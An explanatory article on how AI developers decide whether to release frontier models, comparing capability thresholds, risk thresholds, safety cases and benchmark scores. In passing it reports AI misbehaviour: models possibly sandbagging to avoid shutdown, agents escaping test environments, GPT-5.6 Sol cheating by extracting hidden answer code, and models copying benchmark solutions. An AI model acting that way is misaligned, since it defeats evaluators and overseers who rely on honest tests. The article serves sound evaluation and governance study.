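# Capability thresholds or test scores: how AI developers decide whether a model is safe to release

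## What is a threshold-based release decision?

A threshold-based release decision is a choice about whether, and on what terms, to release an AI model, based on whether the model has reached a level of dangerous ability that the developer fixed in advance. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, make these decisions about a short list of extreme harms. The usual example is help with biological weapons, and most published policies also cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies handle less severe problems, such as biased or false answers, under other policies.

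Developers need threshold-based release decisions because they do not fully know what a new model can do until they have trained and tested it. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A car maker in that position would have to check every new car for unexpected powers, and would be wise to decide beforehand what to do when it finds one.

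### Release and internal use

A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. It can offer the model in a chat product or sell access through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. It can also let those customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls all of this "deployment" and distinguishes it from "development", the work of improving the technology.

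The form of release determines which protections remain effective. While the model runs on computers the company controls, the company can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

A company also uses its models internally, often before releasing them and sometimes without ever releasing them. Staff write code with them and run experiments on them. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) therefore distinguished deployment risks from containment risks. Deployment risks come from active use of a model, including misuse by the company's own employees. Containment risks come from merely possessing the model, since a thief might copy its weights or it might escape during internal use. A rule that covers only release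 does not address containment risks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first reviewed its safety arguments before external launches. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended those reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers internal deployment in some cases, where the concern is a model that evades human oversight.

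### The basic terms

A score is a model's numerical result on a test, such as the share of tasks it solves. A capability evaluation is any test or study meant to show what a model can do, including what it can help people do, and many are much more elaborate than an exam. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a US think tank, starts with an ideal experiment that nobody could run, in which determined amateurs with basic equipment and the model try to make a weapon and are compared with a group that has no model. Researchers can approximate this with harmless laboratory work that poses similar difficulties. Most evaluations when the primer was written were cheaper still, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably can't replace an expert adviser,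 though a model that passes may not be able to either.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs further safeguards or must not be released. Developers derive it from a threat model, which describes who or what could use the model to cause harm, and by what steps. The threshold often concerns uplift, which is how much the model increases someone's ability to do something compared with a stated baseline, such as a search engine and textbooks. The threshold is meant to describe a real-world ability, with test scores as evidence of it, but a policy can also define the threshold as a score. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, defined early signs of autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running without human help) as 50% success on a list of tasks. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model's "score" was a risk level from low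 to critical, not a test result.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, such as aviation's maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that AI companies did not seem to use such limits and had defined their thresholds by capabilities instead. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that companies prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. AI developers lack the long records and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators have, so they measure what a model can do and treat that as a stand-in for risk.

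Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filters, restricted access and protection of the weights against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer takes these safeguards into account.

All of these can contribute to a safety case, a term that AI developers borrowed from industries such as healthcare and car making. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The argument has to reach a conclusion about safety, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states explicitly that showing only that a company ran the best available tests is not enough. A developer can argue either that the model can't do what the harm would require, or that it can but the safeguards are adequate.

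### Three rules applied to one model

Suppose a company has trained a model and worries about one threat: a person with an undergraduate course in biology and no laboratory experience could use the model to grow and release a particular pathogen. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

One rule is to release the model if it solves under 40% of the test. If the model correctly answers 92 of the company's 200 questions on laboratory biology, it scores 46% and the company holds it back. The rule takes little effort to apply, and two people who apply it to the same answers will agree. But it lacks any stated connection between a score of 46% and someone's chance of producing the pathogen.

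Now suppose the rule is "release if it cannot give a novice substantial help with a defined attack". Before testing, the company must define "novice", "substantial" and "attack". Say it counts help as substantial if it gives a novice at least a one-in-ten chance of completing the work. The company recruits sixty novices and gives them the model, a laboratory and a harmless organism that is about as hard to handle as the dangerous one. None of them succeeds. If each had a one-in-ten chance, all sixty would fail in only about two such studies in a thousand (0.9 multiplied by itself sixty times is roughly 0.002). The company concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it, regardless of the 46%. This conclusion depends on the novices having tried as hard as an attacker would, and on good elicitation, which is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools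 or further training.

The rule "release if it adds less than a stated probability of a stated harm" is even more demanding. Suppose a company will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills over a thousand people. Its analysts guess that twenty people a year would try such an attack with the model's help, and that the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 100,000, an effect far too small for a study of sixty people to detect. The added risk is then 1 in 5,000 per year, double the limit, so the company holds the model back. It then adds filters that deny help to nine in ten of the would-be attackers, which lowers the added risk to 1 in 50,000 and allows the release. But if the analysts had guessed five attackers a year instead of twenty, the added risk would have been 1 in 20,000 without filters, and the model would have passed.

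So the same model fails a rule based on test scores, passes one based on capability, and passes or fails one based on risk depending on a guess about how many people would misuse it. The rules also treat safeguards differently. A risk estimate can include them directly, but a capability threshold usually describes the model without them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its next level referred to a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not safety features blocked their use, because someone who stole the model could cheaply remove those features. A policy built on capability thresholds therefore needs a separate clause to define the role of safeguards.

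### If a model reaches level X

A threshold-based release decision usually follows an if-then rule: if a model reaches capability level X, the company must have safeguards Y in place. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment primer, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the company to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and to keep the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. It would probably have to pause development once tests indicate that the model is close to X, because if it found out later, it would already have dangerous weights to protect.

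Threshold-based commitments are attractive partly because people can accept them while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Safeguards are required once a model crosses the threshold, even if that happens next year, and if no model ever does, the developer has agreed to little more than testing.

Crossing a threshold usually changes the conditions of release rather than forbidding it. Anthropic said in 2023 that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. OpenAI's rule of the same year allowed deployment only of models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below. Because this score took safeguards into account, a model that rated "high" without them could still be released if they brought it down to "medium". OpenAI noted that restricting the model to trusted parties might be enough.

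A developer refuses outright to release a model only when the safeguards are not good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve published policies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

Some critics think this leaves companies too much discretion. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that a response plan has to include the option of not releasing a model, and that private firms should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. They were writing as models from Anthropic and Google neared the companies' own thresholds and the companies responded with extra safeguards. The objection is strongest when nobody outside the company has tested the safeguards, because the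 company then both sets the condition and judges whether it has met it.

### Where the policies came from

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt it, in a policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each AI safety level, or ASL, pairs a degree of capability with stricter protections. Anthropic put its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, defined ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with four grades of risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety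 Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in a severe harm, and "early warning evaluations" meant to alert the company before a model reached one of those levels.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies jointly made a similar promise. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, each company agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Companies can define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so the commitments don't settle which kind is best. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work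 on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* announced that 27 nations would also work on shared risk thresholds.

Four more companies have since joined the original sixteen signatories. By METR's latest count, from December 2025, twelve developers had published a frontier safety policy, and nine used capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had policies without them. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities.

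The policies vary in quality and change over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve of them, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on that assessment, three times the current median. METR's index of *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 to v3.4, including the February 2026 rewrite.

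## How does a capability threshold work inside a safety case?

A capability threshold determines which argument for safety a developer has to make. If the model is below the threshold, the developer argues that it could not cause the harm even with every protection removed (an inability argument). If the model is above the threshold, or might be, the safety case has to rely on the safeguards.

### Two branches

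Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has a release rule with two branches. Anthropic may deploy or store a model if its "capabilities are sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". Otherwise, the company must have put stricter protections in place, called the ASL-3 safeguards, and confirmed that the model is far enough below the next threshold. For weapons, the lower threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The next threshold is the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

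Under the rule, Anthropic would apply the stricter safeguards if it could not show that a model was below the threshold, even if it had not found the model to be dangerous. The company expected that it might be unable to show this for long periods, even for models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates four kinds of safety argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, he is in jail. The other two arguments are that he is honest, or that the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond, which for AI would mean relying on a trusted AI adviser. A developer whose model is below the capability threshold uses an inability argument. Above the threshold, the developer relies mainly on control, perhaps with some evidence that the model behaves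 well.

### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks that developers could adapt to their own models. In their main example, a person with no technical expertise wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not let this person work as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Without its diagrams, the argument comes down to five claims:

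1. The person could do the harm only if the model supplied certain abilities.
2. The tests cover those abilities, so a model that had them would do well.
3. The testers brought out everything the model can do.
4. The model's results fall short of the level that would matter.
5. No foreseeable tool or further training will close the gap while the model is in use.

If all five claims hold, the model does not turn a non-expert into an apprentice, whether or not it refuses to help. Test scores support only one of these claims, that the results fall short. The other four need separate evidence, and each has its own defeaters, the safety engineering term for reasons the evidence may fail to support a claim.

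A developer uses threat modelling to show which abilities the harm requires. Goemans and colleagues build threat scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a method and a target, and advise developers to test at least the "easiest" combinations, which demand the least of the model. If the model can't help with the simplest damaging attack, it probably can't help with a harder one. Published research and outside review of the developer's analysis support the claim, but a route to harm missing from the developer's list would invalidate it. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may need their help to compile the list.

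Developers can't list entirely new kinds of attack in advance. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline, but they concede that harm could occur before monitoring detects it and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. So even a safety case based on inability depends partly on what the developer does after release. It also depends on where the developer sets the threshold, because a model can fall below a threshold that is too high and still be dangerous. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI aimed to set thresholds at capability levels associated with "meaningful increases in risk of severe harm".

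Developers cannot easily show that their tests cover the required abilities, because they cannot let a model attack a real power grid. They rely instead on harmless proxy tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. In cybersecurity these are often capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer has to justify both the tasks and the pass mark. To set the pass mark, it needs to estimate how real non-experts and apprentices would score with only an internet search to help them. Experiments can provide an estimate, but volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on.

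The test also has to match the way an attacker would use the model. A non-expert might just chat with it, but someone with more skill could build an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. The agent might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting, and a study in which volunteers talk to a chatbot would not measure that.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing for something easier than the dangerous ability. Anthropic's lower threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This inference is sound if anything able to replace the researcher could also do the software tasks. Once models can do those tasks, the developer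 has to test for the full ability.

### Elicitation

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single success is usually enough to show the ability, but a failure might mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers asked badly. Good elicitation rules out the second explanation. According to METR, the earliest company policies already called for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities.

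Testers can raise a model's performance dramatically by rewriting the prompts, fine-tuning the model, giving it a web browser and other tools, or putting it inside scaffolding, which is software that organises its work over many steps. Anthropic planned to test versions of its models without safety training, so that testers would not mistake a refusal for inability.

Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the threat comes from unsophisticated attackers. For more capable attackers, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training, using a set of practice tasks, until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers should then read the records of individual runs. Testers can also compare their methods with those on public leaderboards, although people who find a better method may keep it to themselves.

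In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered failure after supervised fine-tuning the best evidence that a model lacks an ability. Experts do the task, and testers train the model on a record of their work. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the task, at least not in the way the experts did. Failure after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is weaker evidence because the model may never succeed and so never get a reward to learn from.

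Supervised fine-tuning can also fail to reveal what a model can do. The model may be capable of a different solution from the one demonstrated, the demonstrations may be too few or too similar, or the training may not work properly. A state might also train the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the developer doesn't have. Clymer and colleagues wrote that researchers did not yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively, so that a model somewhat more capable than its tests suggested would still not be dangerous.

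A model might also underperform on purpose, for example to avoid being shut down. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be able to do this, and that it mattered less in a safety case concerned only with human misuse. The same year, Anthropic sketched a hypothetical case in which developers could not rule out either a dangerous ability or deliberate underperformance. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

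Fine-tuning offers some protection against deliberate underperformance, because a model would have difficulty hiding an ability while testers trained it on correct solutions. But a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. If a developer can't rule out deliberate underperformance, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and the developer also needs evidence about what the model is trying to do.

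### Results and later improvements

If the testers have done all this and the results are low, the developer still has to show that the results are correct. A broken tool or a grader that rejects right answers can make a capable model look weak. Anthropic therefore required its staff to explain what caused the results and to check that they reflected the model's abilities, not a problem with the test.

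A wide shortfall is also better evidence than a narrow one, because a narrow one might be due to chance. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task to find out how far it is from being able to do the real one. A model that can't complete even one step of a simplified cyberattack is more reassuring than one that completes every step except the last.

The claim about later improvements is partly a forecast, because after release users build better scaffolding and customers may fine-tune the model. Clymer and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as a discovery that made existing models substantially more capable. Tests run before that discovery would not have revealed the improvement.

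To account for later improvements, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible" it meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. Staff were to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next full assessment. A new assessment was due once six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated, or once effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. Anthropic admitted that estimating such future effects was very difficult.

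A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model if the forecast proves wrong, so it needs a much larger margin at release.

The argument needs all five claims, so it can be no stronger than its weakest one. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions might attach probabilities. If a developer is 90% confident in each claim, and the claims are independent, its confidence that all five hold is only 59% (0.9⁵). If it repeats the tests until it is 99% confident that the results fall short of the threshold, its overall confidence rises only to 65%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the developer chose the right threats, tests and elicitation methods, and running the same tests again won't reduce it. The 59% measures how much support the argument provides, not the probability that the model is safe, since a model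 can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is flawed.

Inability arguments also stop working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capabilities as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on "scalability", meaning how well an argument works for very powerful systems. They reasoned that a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. If they are right, developers of increasingly useful models will eventually have to rely on safeguards instead.

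### The argument from safeguards

For a model that might help people to cause harm, Anthropic's 2025 criteria translate into an argument of this kind:

1. The developer has identified the important ways in which people could misuse the deployed model.
2. Attackers with realistic resources can't reliably get dangerous help past the safeguards.
3. When someone does get past them, the developer notices and repairs the breach in time.
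4. The people whom the model would help can't steal its weights.
5. The model is far enough below the next threshold for these safeguards to suffice.

As with inability, the developer's claim to have identified the important forms of misuse fails if it has missed a route to harm. The evidence that the safeguards hold comes mainly from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat them on the developer's behalf. Anthropic also wanted several layers of defence, so that one could catch what another missed. But a red team works for a limited time, and Clymer and colleagues note that users may collectively put more effort into getting around the safeguards than the evaluators did.

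To show that it can deal with breaches, the developer needs monitoring, records of use and a way to fix weaknesses quickly. If it detects breaches slowly, it can't support this claim even if it then fixes the weakness perfectly, since an attacker may need the information only once. Anthropic also required itself to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk.

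How a developer protects a model's weights depends on who might try to steal them. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, among others. The company expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of staff to work on security or related tasks. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten extremely well-resourced private groups. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This is another inability argument, applied to the next threshold up. If it fails, the safeguards may be too weak, and the security standard will also have excluded attackers whom the model could make more dangerous.

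So a developer that relies on safeguards still has to prove inability at the next threshold, as well as show that its protections work at this one. Clymer and colleagues say a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, applied to whether users and AI systems can evade the controls. The developer still has to think of the right evasion strategies and try them competently. It must also show that the weights are secure, which an inability argument doesn't require.

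An error about safeguards is also likely to do more harm than an error about capability. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is below a threshold, the ordinary protections may still prevent some misuse. Anthropic's less strict ASL-2 standard, for instance, included harmlessness training and automated detection of misuse. If the safeguards fail on a model that is above the threshold, an attacker gets the dangerous help. The safeguards have to keep working for as long as the model is available, so Anthropic planned to review and approve them again at least once a year.

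A company that publishes its model's weights may be unable to show that its safeguards work. Anthropic noted that a model might never pass the red-teaming tests if outsiders had the weights or could fine-tune it without supervision. In practice, a developer that wants to publish weights has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities.

The safeguards branch has one practical advantage: if a red team gets past a filter, the developer can repair it and test it again, whereas more testing won't make a model less able once it has shown a dangerous ability. A company struggling to show that its model lacks such an ability may therefore find it quicker to build the protections, even though it must then defend more claims.

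When the protections weren't ready, Anthropic's policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or using a less capable model for certain subjects. If those did not reduce the risk enough, the company would withdraw the model. If the problem was the security of the model's weights, it would delete them. It expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

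Some thresholds concern what a model might do by itself. For a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Filtering user requests does little against these risks, so the developer needs monitoring and containment that work even if the model tries to evade them, or good evidence about how the model will behave.

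### Safety cases since 2024

The 2024 templates were proposals, and Goemans and colleagues called theirs a proof of concept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* includes a similar sketch, which divides inability into a series of "red lines", but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

Safety engineers have since criticised how narrow such cases can be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until decommissioning. A threshold-based argument written for a release decision covers only part of that period. It can be correct about the released product and still leave out harm during training, when the model already has many of its abilities and the developer knows less about them.

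After its own agents had escaped their test environments, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI did not claim that it could yet write full safety cases. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

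The guidelines cover alignment training, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. Several senior managers would review the safety argument and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. These measures belong mostly to the safeguards branch, since they matter only if the model could do damage without them. The Indian Express reported that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, so they do not replace a release rule like Anthropic's.

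In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought full implementation would be a large improvement but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his concerns was the reliance on lists of risks. The 2024 inability template has the same weakness, because a developer can address every listed danger and still miss one that nobody thought to include.

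By 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before external release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model because it is less certain of the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, the argument for safety has to rely more on alignment and other controls.

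Outsiders have also begun to examine parts of that argument. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

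## Why not decide release by test scores?

An inability argument needs five claims, and test scores support only one of them. A developer could avoid arguing for the other four by promising to release a model only if it scores below a fixed number on a fixed test. That rule would be easy to apply and easy for outsiders to check.

### What scores offer

Test scores can show differences between models that are both below a threshold. For example, one might solve 20% of a test and the other 45%. Anyone with the questions and access to the model can also repeat the test and should get the same result, apart from some variation due to chance.

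Scores also let people compare models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI companies' biological-risk tests for the research group Epoch AI. About 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, here meaning sets of questions that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg concluded that only the benchmarks allowed easy numerical comparison between companies and over time.

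They had more trouble with Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would seem to be 125%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of possible scores.

Repeated scores also show trends. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in line with the trend, and partly for this reason judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. If METR had recorded only that this model and its predecessor were both below a threshold, the record would not have shown how fast OpenAI's models were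 approaching that threshold.

Finally, a rule based on scores leaves the company less to judge. In an inability argument, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether its own threat model and elicitation are good enough. A company that has published a limit of 40% has little left to decide if its model scores 46%. An outside tester can reduce the company's discretion further. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, tests every model on its public dashboard with the same setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

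### What a cut-off loses

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a 10% chance that a novice using the model could complete a dangerous piece of laboratory work. The novice's chance is 9% with one model, 11% with a second and 60% with a third. The developer applies ordinary protections to the first model and the same strict protections to the other two, even though the second is only slightly more dangerous than the first and the third is far more dangerous than either.

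Developers reduce this problem by setting several thresholds. As Ho and Berg read the policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a tier for models that meaningfully help people with few resources and a moderate scientific background, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher tier for models that help well-resourced experts. With more tiers, each step up in protection can be smaller, so it matters less which side of a threshold a model falls on. But near-equal models can still fall into different tiers, and the developer has to define and test for every tier it adds. The closer together the tiers are, the more precise those tests must be.

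A rule based on scores has the same weakness, because the company still has to choose whether to release. With a 200-question test and a 40% limit, it would release a model that answered 79 questions correctly and hold back one that answered 80. The company could avoid this jump only by tightening protections gradually as the score rose. It can do this with some protections, such as limits on how many customers get access, but it must either publish a model's weights or withhold them. The loss of information is therefore a stronger reason to report scores alongside any threshold decision than to base the decision on scores.

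### One model, several scores

A model's test score can depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. A score used to decide release should depend mainly on the model.

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that give the player no instructions. It doesn't test for dangerous abilities. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, ran one model with two different harnesses and published the results in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and determines what the model can remember between moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

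| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's harness and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with the standard harness and maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A company that had set its limit at 80% would have released the model or held it back depending on the harness.

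ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. A release decision needs the second kind of result, since an inability argument depends on full elicitation. But if each company uses its own harness, outsiders can no longer compare the scores directly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced how this confused people at Astra's launch. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large gain.

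Scores also depend on how testers mark the answers. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. The lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

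There are arguments for each method. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it may have been able to do it without cheating, and finding a flaw in a test environment is a skill that matters for cybersecurity. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. So METR still relied on scores, some of them supplied by OpenAI, and had to judge which ones to believe.

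### Faulty tests

Even with an agreed setup and marking scheme, the test itself may be flawed. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks and withdrew its support for both.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden automated tests check the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests demanded details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function to be called `get_annotation`, so a working program that used another name would fail.

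That percentage amounts to about 82 faulty problems. If nobody could solve those legitimately, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so models may have had only about three percentage points left to gain legitimately.

OpenAI also found a fault that raised scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which meant the models had seen that material during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A developer can't correct for the two faults by moving the pass mark, because one lowers scores, the other raises them, and their effects differ between models.

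OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. By July, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company retracted its recommendation. Reviewers working with AI agents had marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers had marked 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

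A model that scores 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so lenient that they accepted incomplete work. Copying may also have raised the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

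These faults matter for release because OpenAI uses evaluations of this kind under its Preparedness Framework, and it acknowledged that flawed ones can misrepresent safety cases. If a release rule requires a low score, tests that reject correct answers are the more dangerous fault, because they make a capable model look safe. Lenient tests and leaked answers inflate scores, which can hold back models that could have been released.

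Outsiders could find many of these errors because the tasks were public. A private test may have just as many, but only the company that runs it can check for them. However, publishing a test also lets its answers leak into training data, so developers have to give up some outside scrutiny to keep a test secure.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A sound test also stops being informative once models score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025 that models had already saturated most public biology question sets.

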